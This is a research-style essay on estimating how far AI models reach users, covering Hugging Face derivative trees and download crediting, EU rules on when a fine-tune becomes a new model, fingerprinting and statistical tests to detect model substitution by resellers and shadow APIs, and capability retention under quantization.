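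Most fine-tunes are close descendants of their base model. Of the 191,072 with a recorded parent, 40,922 (21%) started from a model that was itself a fine-tune, and 10,965 (6%) go back at least one generation further. A few chains of fine-tunes are nearly 40 generations long.

Recorded fine-tunes made up about 10% of the 1.86 million models. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 pairs of parent and child models. That many pairs would suggest that very roughly 17% of models had a recorded parent, once adapters, quantized copies and merges are included. Many of the others are probably derivatives too. Models with no recorded relatives are far more likely to have pages without any description, so their makers may not have documented anything, including the base model.

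A later study, *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026), found a recorded parent for 750,495 of 2,556,240 models, or 29%. Wei and colleagues read each model's tag first. If it had none, they searched three other metadata fields, including one that holds the base model's name for adapters made with PEFT, a popular training library. These fields recover some links that the tags miss, but they may not explain the whole rise from 17% to 29%. The data are from February 2026, and makers may have become better at tagging since the earlier study. Wei and colleagues don't report how many links came from each field, so measuring how much the extra fields contributed to the rise would require running both methods on the same set of models.

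They also found that 44% of the models in their network belong to a single connected group. It includes Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Qwen1.5-7B, which don't descend from one another. Models with several parents join these separate families. Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, for instance, has both a Google image model and a Qwen language model among its parents. Crediting the whole group's downloads to one ancestor would therefore be meaningless.

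The trees can also separate related models. Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B are two sizes of the same release, but each has its own tree. Versions such as Qwen2 and Qwen3 are usually not linked either. Anyone who wants a total for all Qwen models has to join these trees by hand.

### What counts as a derivative?

After removing faulty links and those of unclear type, Wei and colleagues had a network of 685,139 models, including 61,386 base models. The number of derivatives depends heavily on which types a researcher includes:

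| Derivatives included | Number | With at least 200 downloads, if they match the site average |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 653,042 | 94,000 |
| All except quantized copies | 528,134 | 76,000 |
| Fine-tunes and merges | 257,957 | 37,000 |
| Fine-tunes only | 243,502 | 35,000 |

The last column uses the finding in Hugging Face's August 2026 report that 14.4% of the site's models had at least 200 lifetime downloads. Its figures are only illustrative, because derivatives may be more or less popular than other models. The counts for each type add up to about 29,000 more derivatives than the network contains, so some models probably appear under two types.

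Excluding quantized copies makes sense when measuring how much new work people base on a model, because quantizing a model adds no training. It would be a mistake when measuring use, because many people run quantized copies at home. Requiring a minimum number of downloads removes abandoned experiments, but it would also remove a popular app's fine-tune if the app's owner downloaded it only once.

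Spam is harder to filter. One person with a script can upload hundreds of nearly identical fine-tunes in a week, and some may pass the download minimum if the script also downloads them. Counting each uploader only once per base model would reduce this distortion, because the number of accounts that modified the model is harder to inflate than the number of files.

Even an accurate count of derivatives is a poor guide to how many people use a model. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes. Its list of the 50 most fine-tuned models includes OPT-125M, the vLLM test model that hardly anyone uses for real work. No model name on the list gives a size above 9 billion parameters. People fine-tune small models because they can do it cheaply on their own hardware. A frontier model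 with hundreds of billions of parameters may have few public derivatives and still reach far more people, some of them through a single derivative such as Composer 2.

### Crediting downloads to the original model

Suppose a base model has 100,000 downloads, a fine-tune of it has 40,000, and a quantized copy of the fine-tune has 60,000. The whole family has 200,000 downloads. The fine-tune and its copy account for 100,000 of these, so a table that adds this subtotal to the family's total would count them twice and give 300,000. A researcher can avoid this by following each model's links up to the base model and crediting its downloads there once.

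A merged model can descend from several base models, so it can't always be traced to a single root. If a merge of two families has 30,000 downloads, crediting each family with 15,000 keeps the overall total correct, though the equal split is arbitrary. A researcher who wants to know how many downloads contain any part of a particular base model should instead credit that model with all 30,000, but then the totals for different families can't be added together.

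Adapters can cause the same user to be counted twice in a model family's download total. An adapter works only with its base model, so a new user normally has to download both. If 10,000 people do this, the adapter's page and the base model's page each gain 10,000 downloads, and the family total rises by 20,000. Adapters are the most common type of derivative in Wei and colleagues' network, with 270,177 models. It's probably best to leave their downloads out of the family total and report them separately.

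Some derivatives come from the base model's own developer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appears in the network as a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B, but Qwen published both. An estimate of downstream exposure should group a developer's own versions with the original and count only other people's as downstream. The result is still a number of downloads, with all the faults of Hugging Face's counter.

### Forecasting the number of fine-tunes

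The ten largest families in Laufer and colleagues' data grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Bhandari and colleagues tried to predict this kind of growth with a formula that other researchers had developed for citations of scientific papers:

**fine-tunes after t months = e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) ÷ σ)) − 1**

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function, which rises from 0 to 1 as time passes. The number of fine-tunes therefore levels off at e^λ − 1, where λ is what Bhandari and colleagues call relative fitness. Immediacy, μ, determines how soon the growth comes, and longevity, σ, how long it lasts. If λ is 7 and μ and σ are both 1, a model has about 32 fine-tunes after 2.7 months, 680 after a year and eventually 1,100. Raising λ from 7 to 8 almost triples the final number.

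Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the formula fits most models well, but their published values make it an unsafe basis for predicting how many fine-tunes a model will eventually have. They mark the fit as failed for 10 of the 50 most fine-tuned models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Another 10 have a λ above 30,000, which implies a final number of fine-tunes with more than 10,000 digits. Even Qwen1.5-0.5B's much lower λ of 21.2 implies about 1.7 billion fine-tunes, more than 500 times the number of models of every kind on Hugging Face. The curve may still follow past growth closely, because very different values of the three parameters can produce similar curves over the first few months.

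They also applied the formula to downloads. From 20 days of data on DeepSeek-R1, they forecast 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days of its release. Lambert and Brand counted 128 million downloads for all DeepSeek models combined by January 2026, about nine months after that period ended, so the forecast seems to have been at least ten times too high.

### Testing for ancestry when the tag is missing

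The rest of a model's metadata can hint at its family. Laufer and colleagues found that related models have much more similar metadata than random models do. However, two fine-tunes of the same base resemble each other more than either resembles the base. The closest match to an untagged model is therefore more likely to be a sibling than the parent, though a tagged sibling would still point to the right family. Licences are less helpful because they differ between parent and child in 15% of pairs, and the child's is often more permissive. A search for models under Meta's Llama licence would miss Llama derivatives whose makers listed them under another licence.

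Comparing the weights is more direct. A model's weights start as random numbers, so two models trained separately will have very different numbers in corresponding positions, even if they have the same design. A fine-tune starts with the base model's weights and usually changes them only slightly. The correlation between a model's weights and the base model's is therefore close to one for a light fine-tune and close to zero for an unrelated model. Quantization rounds the numbers but leaves the correlation high. Someone who wants to hide the base can rearrange the model's internal units, which changes the order of the weights but not the model's answers. A good test has to look for such rearrangements before comparing the weights.

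Other tests compare how models behave. Wei and colleagues mention LLM DNA, which builds a profile of each model from its responses, and a method that compares how models' gradients (the directions in which training would push their weights) change under small disturbances. Response profiles don't require the weights, so they can also help identify the model behind a live service. But they may not distinguish copying from distillation, since a model trained on another's answers can behave like it without sharing any weights. Similar training data could also explain why two models with unrelated weights behave alike.

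Even a test with a low error rate can produce many false matches, because there are so many possible parents. Suppose a test wrongly links 1% of unrelated pairs. Comparing one untagged model with all 61,386 base models in Wei and colleagues' network would produce about 610 false matches, and usually only one true one. The researcher can narrow the search first by reading config.json, which lists design details that fine-tuning rarely changes, such as the number of layers. If only 20 base models have the same design, the expected number of false matches falls to about 0.2.

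The error rate also depends on which pairs of models the test's developers tried. A test can be nearly perfect at telling a Qwen derivative from a Llama derivative but poor at the harder task of telling whether a model derives from Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Crediting downloads to a model family usually requires only the easier distinction.

### Cursor's undisclosed base model

Cursor keeps Composer 2's weights private, so none of the public trees would include the model, and an outsider couldn't have compared its weights with Kimi K2.5's. The evidence for its base is still very strong, because Cursor and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2.5, have both confirmed it. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, a post on Cursor's website, Rush names Kimi K2.5 as the open model that Cursor started from. Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor on building on Kimi K2.5, in a statement that Willison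 (2026) quoted on 20 March.

eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Cursor confirmed the connection only after users had noticed it. The case therefore doesn't show how many other products have an undisclosed base model. A company that removes the base model's name from its product before launch may never have to disclose it.

Cursor also retrained a smaller open Qwen model to test its training method, but there is no sign that it ever offered this private derivative to customers. Even a complete list of private derivatives would therefore need user numbers for each one.

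Kimi's role in Cursor may not last. In its Composer 2.5 announcement, Cursor said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. Programmers who switch to that model would no longer count toward Kimi K2.5's reach, though they might notice little difference in the editor.

### Hosted fine-tunes and distillation

Fine-tunes of closed models have no public record of their base model either, because they stay on the developer's machines. An outsider would have to rely on customers who mention their fine-tunes in a press release or case study, and those customers are unlikely to be typical.

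Distillation is harder to trace because even the developer of the original model may not know which models learned from it. Collecting enough answers to train another model can take a huge number of requests, which the developer might notice in its API records. But those records don't show which model someone trained on the answers, how much that model learned or how many people use it.

*Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) tried to trace such connections from what developers publish. It distinguishes 13 ways in which a model can depend on other models or on data. Only one, adapting another model's weights, corresponds to the links in a Hugging Face family tree. Another is distillation. Developers also use models to write, label and filter training data and to rate a new model's answers.

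Hong and colleagues found 2,778 dependencies by hand for 15 families of open and closed models, some of them nine steps removed from the final model. Models can pass on errors as well as capabilities through these steps. Hong and colleagues learned from Anthropic's technical report on Claude 4 that an early version had accidentally been trained on false statements generated by Claude 3 and then repeated them.

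The number of recorded dependencies reflects how much a developer discloses as well as how much it borrows. The map for OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, has 1,357 dependencies, about half as many as Hong and colleagues found for all 15 families together. The institute is known for publishing its training data and methods, so the high count probably doesn't mean that OLMo depends on other models far more than its competitors do. A developer that discloses little could have distilled a rival's model extensively and still have almost no recorded dependencies.

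The maps also don't show how much capability each dependency passed on. A developer might use one model to delete duplicate web pages and another to write a million worked solutions to maths problems. Each counts as one dependency, but the second could affect the new model's ability in maths far more. The maps can still help decide which models belong on the separate line for distilled capability.

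### When does a fine-tune become a new model?

A company can retrain a model so heavily that calling it the same model becomes misleading. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that, under the AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a new model if modifying someone else's general-purpose model takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission expects a modification that large to change the model significantly. It set the limit relative to the original because training on the same data takes more computing for a large model than for a small one.

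The modifier's duties, such as documenting the new training data, cover only the modification. But if the original model poses a systemic risk, the modified one is treated as posing one too, and its provider has to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission expects most fine-tunes to fall below the limit, according to its *General FAQ*. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

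Composer 2 is probably one of the exceptions. If the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the total computing, as Cursor's Lee Robinson said, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as the original model's, or about nine times the Commission's limit. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says its additional training made up 85% of the total, which is almost six times as much as the original. If Cursor measures computing as the Commission does and offers these models in the EU, it would be the provider of both.

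Many developers don't publish how much computing they used. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the figure, the limit becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. For example, if the original took 5 × 10²⁴ operations and has no systemic-risk status, the normal limit would be about 1.7 × 10²⁴, but the substitute limit would be a fiftieth of that. A developer that withheld the figure would therefore make the modifier more likely to count as a provider.

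When someone fine-tunes a model through an API, it may be unclear who counts as the modifier. The European Commission would decide case by case, and who controls the weights may be an important factor. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on OpenAI's machines may therefore not be the modifier.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is only a rough guide to how much the model has changed. A short round of training on a narrow subject might give it a dangerous skill, while a much longer one on familiar data might change little. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), which the Joint Research Centre released three months after the guidelines, proposes measuring the change in behaviour. This can be done by comparing how well the original and modified models perform in different areas, or by comparing their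 answers to individual questions.

Comparing two models' scores can miss differences that comparing their answers would reveal. If both models get 80 out of 100 questions right but fail on entirely different ones, their scores are identical even though one is right and the other wrong on 40 questions.

Because such testing is expensive, Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider predicting the change from the training method and the amount of computing and data used. These predictions would need checking against direct tests on many modified models. The paper doesn't set a threshold for either approach, treating that as a matter of policy and law. The Commission's one-third threshold is therefore the only concrete limit so far, and it is much easier to apply.

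If an authority also used the limit to decide which model each user counts toward, everyone who chose Composer 2 would count toward Cursor's model and none toward Kimi K2.5. That would be reasonable for assigning legal duties, since Moonshot had no control over what Cursor did, but it would hide one of the largest known channels through which Kimi's capability spread. An estimate of Kimi's downstream exposure should therefore include heavily retrained derivatives but list them separately, with the base model's share of the compute for each.

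## How can an outsider tell which model is answering?

Outsiders can compare two models' weights only if both makers publish them. With a wrapper, a reseller or a private derivative such as Composer 2, they can usually examine only the product's responses. If they can identify the model from the responses, they can estimate the served share without the owner's help.

The name on a product is weak evidence of which model is answering, because the seller chooses it and the buyer can't check it. A label such as "powered by Claude" also leaves open which Claude model the product uses, and whether that model answers every request or only the difficult ones.

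Asking the model itself is hardly better. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 well-known models ten times each which model they were, and only 20 of the 250 answers (8%) were exactly right. An answer with the right developer but the wrong version presumably counted as an error, but models also get their developer wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified itself as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini all ten times. In the adversarial tests of *STEMMA* (2026), models that misstated their developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so a survey based on such answers would probably overcount those companies' models.

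Training data may explain many of these errors. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes models that give out another company's API links, typically because their training text often mentions popular services. A wrapper's owner can also add a hidden instruction telling the model to use any name they choose.

### Matching responses to a library

Fingerprinting works because models respond differently to the same question even when they are equally capable. Yan and colleagues use multiple-choice questions with no right answer. They put each question to every candidate model many times and record how often it picks each option. They then put the same questions to the unknown model and calculate which candidate's record best explains its answers.

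Here is how four models answered two of these questions, each with six options, in 20 attempts:

| Model | Choose an African animal | Choose a shape for board-game tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Giraffe 20 | Knight 19, cube 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Elephant 18, giraffe 2 | Thimble 20 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Zebra 17, lion 3 | Cone 19, cube 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Lion 20 | Car 20 |

Suppose an app answers "elephant" and "thimble". The method estimates the probability of each choice as (times chosen + 1) ÷ (attempts + number of options). The added 1 keeps the probability above zero for options a model happened not to choose. For Claude Sonnet 5, "elephant" has a probability of 19 ÷ 26 and "thimble" 21 ÷ 26. For each of the other three models, each word has a probability of 1 ÷ 26. The pair is therefore 19 × 21 = 399 times as likely to come from Claude Sonnet 5 as from any one of the others.

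How well a question distinguishes between models depends heavily on its wording. When Yan and colleagues asked for the most iconic animal symbol of Africa, all four models chose the lion every time.

With ten questions, the method picked the right model out of 25 in 99% of trials on average. With 21 questions, it was right at least 99% of the time for every model. Most of the remaining errors involved closely related models, such as Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. Yan and colleagues designed the method for websites that want to know which model is behind a visiting agent, and they present it as a security risk. But an auditor could also use it by asking a product that browses the web to open a page containing the questions. In tests with four agents and seven models, the method identified the model from 30 answers 99.7% of the time.

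Auditors of resellers have used LLMmap, an older method. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), it sends eight fixed questions to an application, and a model trained for the task identifies the exact model version from the answers.

A simple matching calculation like the one above always produces a best match, even if the true model isn't in the library, so anyone using it also needs a rule for rejecting matches that are too poor.

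### Testing whether the claimed model is answering

Sometimes the auditor only needs to know whether a service runs the model it claims to. Model Equality Testing (MET), which Gao, Liang and Guestrin published in 2025, checks this without a library. The auditor sends the same prompts to the developer's own API and to the suspect service, then measures how different the two sets of answers are, for example by comparing them position by position and counting the mismatches.

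Some difference is inevitable, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. To find out how much to expect, the auditor mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and measures the difference again. If only 12 of 1,000 random splits produce a difference as large as the real one, chance alone would produce such a difference about 1.2% of the time. This is below the usual 5% limit, so the auditor concludes that the two services' answers differ.

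The test doesn't show which model the suspect service uses. It also isn't suitable for most wrappers, because a wrapper that uses the model it claims to use would still fail if its hidden instructions changed the answers. The test is better suited to resellers that promise the same output as the official API.

### The audit of shadow APIs

Shadow APIs make this promise, and they are popular among researchers who can't afford official access or live where it isn't available. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the code of papers accepted at two large AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used language-model APIs, 21 used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the addresses of these services, which led to more projects and services, and repeated the search until they found nothing new.

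Researchers found 17 shadow APIs in 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals without a transparent, verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four services had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

Zhang and colleagues tested three popular services between September and December 2025. Each claimed to offer the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which gave 24 endpoints (one model at one service). They used LLMmap to identify the model behind each endpoint. Eleven of the 24 (45.83%) failed the check because the best match was a different model:

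| Best match | Endpoints |
|---|---|
| The claimed model, at a normal distance | 10 |
| The claimed model, but unusually distant | 3 |
| Another model from the same developer | 7 |
| Another developer's model | 4 |

The last row matters most for estimating downstream exposure. Three of the nine endpoints sold as GPT models matched models from other developers. If those matches are right, requests to these endpoints don't count as use of OpenAI's models. Requests to an endpoint that matched a different OpenAI model would still count toward OpenAI's total, but not toward the total for the model on the label.

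Some of the matches are doubtful. One endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, and one sold as GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o, but a dishonest seller would have little reason to replace a cheap model with a more expensive one.

I also doubt the most striking result, that GPT-5 at two of the services was really GLM-4-9B, an open model with only 9 billion parameters. On AIME 2025, a difficult maths competition, these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can keep up with the claimed model on standard tests, because Qwen2.5-7B nearly equalled GPT-4o-mini on a set of science questions. But Qwen2.5-7B scored 3% on AIME against GPT-4o-mini's 14%, and GPT-5 is much harder to imitate. The endpoints' responses were also 59% and 79% further from their best match than the official GPT-5's responses were from theirs. More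 likely, the true model was missing from the library and GLM-4-9B was the closest entry. The true model could even have been GPT-5 with unusual settings.

The accuracy results show that an endpoint can pass a fingerprint check and still perform much worse than the official API. On MedQA, a test based on the American medical licensing exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through all three resellers, though all three endpoints passed the fingerprint check for this model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers were running the real Gemini with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money. If so, a user count should include these customers, but a capability-weighted estimate should give their use much less weight.

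MET also detected differences in 40 of 66 comparisons between the resellers and the official APIs. Changed settings can also make the answers differ, so these 40 comparisons didn't necessarily all involve fake models.

To check their methods, Zhang and colleagues built six test endpoints of their own, three honest and three that secretly ran another model:

| Method | Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
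|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3% | 5% |
| MET | 4.67% | 18.67% |

These error rates are low enough to suggest that the audit found real problems. But the test endpoints covered only three kinds of substitution, and every model was known in advance. The rates could be considerably higher for a model that isn't in the library.

Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as evidence of which model is answering, not as proof, and they don't claim to know whether a seller intended to deceive. Lower accuracy or slower responses alone don't identify the model. Passing both tests doesn't prove that a service is genuine either, because a good enough imitation could pass and a reseller could switch models the next day. The results apply only to the three services tested, and the other 14 could be better or worse. The researchers also didn't measure traffic, so the results don't show that 46% of all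 shadow API traffic goes to fake models.

### Detecting partial substitution

A reseller can save money with less risk of detection by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If it diverts one request in ten, most responses are still genuine, and a test based on the average response may not detect the substitution.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, July 2026) proposes a method called IRIS, which prompts the service for random output, such as 16 coin flips or eight digits. Language models are poor at randomness, and their errors differ. For example, one model might produce too many sevens, while another rarely repeats a digit. IRIS first learns these patterns from known models, then counts how many of the suspect service's responses would be unusual for the claimed model.

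This count also gives an estimate of the share of requests the service diverts. Suppose 5% of the claimed model's responses look unusual, compared with 75% of the substitute's. If 21 of 80 responses from the service (about 26%) look unusual, the service diverts about (26 − 5) ÷ (75 − 5) = 30% of requests to the substitute.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested IRIS by mixing real responses from 17 models on OpenRouter. With 80 requests per audit, IRIS detected a substitute in 30% of audits when it handled 10% of requests, 67% when it handled 20%, 85% at 30% and 96% at 50%. It wrongly flagged honest services in 1.7% of audits. When the researchers removed the substitute from the library, IRIS still detected 78% of the cases with 30% substitution. It could then give only a minimum for the substitute's share, because the rate at which that model's responses would look unusual was unknown.

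These figures exclude 54 of the 272 model pairs because IRIS couldn't separate them well enough. Many were close relatives, such as two sizes of Qwen3, or GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini. This is a serious gap because a smaller model from the same family is one of the most obvious substitutes for a reseller. IRIS also found differences in 14 of 15 comparisons between hosts running the same open model. The researchers attribute these to quantization and differences in the hosts' software, so a detected difference doesn't necessarily mean that another model is answering.

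*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) focuses on avoiding such false alarms. Honest hosts choose different temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), and some discourage repetition or add default instructions. These choices tend to shift all of a service's responses in the same direction, while partial substitution adds a few responses that are very different from the rest.

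The auditor first runs the claimed model on a separate machine and calculates how surprising each of the service's responses is to it. The score for a response is

**z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation**

where the surprise of each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The model's own text scores around zero, while text from another model often scores much higher. Next, the auditor looks for the temperature at which the service's scores average as close to zero as possible. This removes most of the shift that all the responses share. Finally, the auditor counts the responses that still score above 3 and compares the total with the number expected from honest services. In one of the tests, API-TAIL flagged a service if more than 7 of 200 responses exceeded 3.

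Mei and colleagues set such limits by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. When they left out the settings that discourage repetition, the audit wrongly flagged the model developer's own API 27% of the time in one test.

With all the configurations included, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma 4 31B. Mei and colleagues then simulated services that sent 10% of requests to another model. With 200 requests, API-TAIL caught the substitution in at least 69% of audits in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. Adapted versions of MET and another existing test caught no substitutions at the 10% rate in the main comparisons.

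The three weak settings all involved the previous release of the same model, Qwen3.6-27B:

| How the substitute was served | Power with 200 requests | Power with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Outside host, short responses | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Developer's platform, short responses | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Developer's platform, long responses | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the last case, replacing a quarter of the requests raised the power only to 0.07. API-TAIL may therefore miss a host that keeps running an old version after announcing an upgrade.

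API-TAIL also needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to check a service that claims to offer GPT-5 or Claude. And it is unsuitable for most wrappers. An endpoint that openly added its own instructions failed 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones.

### Correcting a survey for test errors

Suppose a researcher tests many products and wants to know how many don't run the model they claim to. The share that fails the test isn't the answer, because some honest products fail and some dishonest ones pass. If the researcher knows how often each error happens, the true share is

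**true share = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)**

This is the same calculation that IRIS uses for responses, applied to products.

Suppose that 30% of products fail the test, the false-alarm rate is 0.069 and the detection rate is 0.69. The true share of dishonest products is then (0.30 − 0.069) ÷ (0.69 − 0.069), or about 37%. The correction raises the estimate because more dishonest products pass the test than honest ones fail it.

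The two error rates come from API-TAIL, but nobody has carried out this survey. 0.069 is the highest false-alarm rate among the 26 honest endpoints, and 0.69 is the lowest power among the 13 better settings. The result depends heavily on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Estimated true share when 30% fail |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 25% |
| 0.69 | 37% |
| 0.42 | 66% |

A researcher who doesn't know which substitutes the sellers use can't tell which row applies. The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 200 randomly chosen products, the 95% range for the flagged rate is about 24% to 36%, which becomes 27% to 47% after correction. If the share of products that fail is below the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number, and the best estimate is zero.

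The 37% estimate is a share of products, not requests. If each of these products uses a substitute model for 10% of its requests and all products have equal traffic, the claimed models still answer about 96% of requests.

The formula can also estimate what share of products run a particular model. Suppose fingerprinting identifies 20% of apps as running Claude Sonnet 5. If it recognises 80% of the apps that do and misidentifies 2% of the others, the corrected share is (20 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2) = 23%. These rates have to be measured on products like those in the survey, because rates measured on a plain API would greatly overstate how accurate fingerprinting is on wrappers.

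### Why wrappers are harder to identify

The hidden instructions that a wrapper adds can greatly change how the model responds. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tested fingerprinting on 12 models behind 18 sets of instructions, for products such as medical assistants, shopping advisers and coding tools. LLMmap identified the right model out of 27 only 36.6% of the time, compared with 96% in Zhang and colleagues' tests on plain endpoints. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but such a large drop suggests that hidden instructions are a major obstacle to identifying the model.

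Many wrappers also refuse questions unrelated to their purpose. In Li and colleagues' tests, a standard filter rejected 133 of LLMmap's 144 questions as off-topic. Their method, AdaptPrint, uses questions that suit the product, and the filter rejected only 3 of 54. For example, AdaptPrint might ask a medical assistant about a diagnosis, then ask each candidate model the same question. It also gives the candidates the first part of the product's answer to continue, and asks both the product and the candidates a follow-up question. It then selects the candidate whose responses are most similar to the product's.

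AdaptPrint identified the right model 80.6% of the time and included it in its top five 92.1% of the time. That may be good enough for a survey that corrects for errors, but an identification of a single product would be wrong about one time in five. Li and colleagues wrote the hidden instructions for their tests themselves, using examples from public code, so performance on commercial products could differ.

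The model is even harder to identify in more complicated products. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that memory, outside databases and tools all affect what a model writes. In some products, one model rewrites the user's question, a second answers it and a third edits the answer. A fingerprint of the final text might identify the model that edited the answer but miss the one that wrote it.

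Routing can also hide a model from an auditor. If a wrapper sends easy questions to a cheap model and difficult ones to a frontier model, an auditor who asks for coin flips or a favourite animal may reach only the cheap model and wrongly conclude that the product never uses the other. IRIS's estimates of a substitute's share assume that the service chooses at random which requests the substitute answers, which wouldn't be true here. The auditor would need test questions that resemble what real users ask, in roughly the same proportions. The auditor may also need more than one subscription, because the owner could give free and paying users different models.

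Fine-tuning can change the preferences that a fingerprint relies on. Composer 2's answers, for example, might not match Kimi K2.5's after so much extra training. Zhang and colleagues warn that responses alone can't establish whether a substitute is fine-tuned, distilled, quantized or a different version. A dishonest seller could also fine-tune a model to fool the test. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite GhostPrint, a method that trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

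Libraries also go out of date. Yan and colleagues treat every updated model as a new one and collect its answers again, though they can usually reuse the questions. Their main test used 30 questions and 51 answers to each, which takes 1,530 requests per model. That is few requests for one update, but someone has to notice that the model has changed, and old products may still use the earlier version.

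An outsider can't add a private model to the library without knowing at least one product that runs it. Several methods are designed to detect when no entry fits. AdaptPrint, for example, accepts a match only if the best candidate scores clearly higher than the second best. An "unknown" result is useful in a survey because assigning every product to its nearest match would inflate the totals for models in the library.

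Other evidence can make the task easier by reducing the number of candidates. When Li and colleagues limited the choice to 12 models instead of 27, AdaptPrint's accuracy rose from 80.6% to 87.0%. If a contract-drafting app's subprocessor list names only OpenAI and Anthropic, an auditor could start with those companies' current models.

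## How much of the model's capability reaches the user?

A fingerprint can show that a product runs a particular model, but not how well the model works there. A host may run the right model badly, and a good product may get more out of it than the developer's own API does. For a given test, retention is

**retention = (deployed score − chance score) ÷ (reference score − chance score)**

The chance score is what random guessing would get, such as 25% on a test with four options per question. The reference score comes from the model as its developer offers it.

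*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compares a small Qwen-based reasoning model with a copy that stores its weights in 3 bits instead of 16. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, the score fell from 50.0% to 41.9%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so retention above chance is (41.9 − 25) ÷ (50.0 − 25) = 0.68. Dividing the raw scores would give 0.84, but this overstates retention because random guessing would count as retaining half of the model's capability.

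| Test | 16-bit score | 3-bit score | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 91.1 | 90.1 | 0.99 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 93.2 | 91.0 | 0.98 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.7 | 27.2 | 0.72 |
| GPQA (science) | 50.0 | 41.9 | 0.68 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 45.6 | 30.0 | 0.66 |

The average score fell from 63.5% to 56.0%, a retention of 0.88, but none of the five tests has a retention close to that. Users of the copy lose almost nothing on school maths but a third of the original model's score on competition problems.

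The GPQA result is unreliable. A 4-bit copy in the same study scored 58.1%, a retention of 1.32, and rounding the weights is unlikely to have made the model a third better at science. The scores are consistent with a single run of 198 questions, which would put the 95% range for the 0.68 retention at about 0.3 to 1. A 3-bit copy made another way scored 48.0% on GPQA but again 30.0% on AIME, so the loss on AIME is more believable.

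Measuring retention also requires a test of the right difficulty. GSM8K is so easy for this model that it shows hardly any loss. If a test is too hard, the reference model does no better than guessing and the formula divides by zero. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of quantized coding agents, left out its hardest problems because every model scored 0% on them.

Fine-tuning can make a model better in one field and worse in others. Composer 2, for example, probably gained in code and lost in poetry. A product can also expose only a small part of a model. An airline's support bot might run a frontier model at full strength but refuse to discuss anything except flights. Its retention would then be about one for rebooking and zero for chemistry. For a forecast of economic effects, it makes sense to weight the tests by what the bot's users ask, but an assessment of chemical weapons risk should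 use the zero for chemistry.

### Quantization

*compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare models' answers. It warns that some hosts, notably those reached through OpenRouter, may serve models at 8-bit precision or lower without saying so.

Larger models usually lose little performance when their weights are stored in 4 bits. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found almost no loss at 4 bits, but a loss of more than 7% at 3 bits for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), most of Qwen3-30B's losses on reasoning tests at 4 bits were under 4 points, but the much smaller Qwen3-4B's score on AIME fell sharply.

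Some studies report larger losses from quantization. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports such large drops at 4 bits on three tests that the researchers continued with only the 8-bit version. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) found an average decline of 7.16% on GSM8K and frequent complete failure on AIME. Small models declined most in that study, so the studies that found smaller losses are probably a better guide to frontier models, though a trillion-parameter model could behave differently again.

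Quantized models also tend to give longer answers. In the comparison above, the 3-bit copy's answers were about 22% longer on average. An estimate that measures use in tokens would therefore give the degraded copy more weight for the same number of questions.

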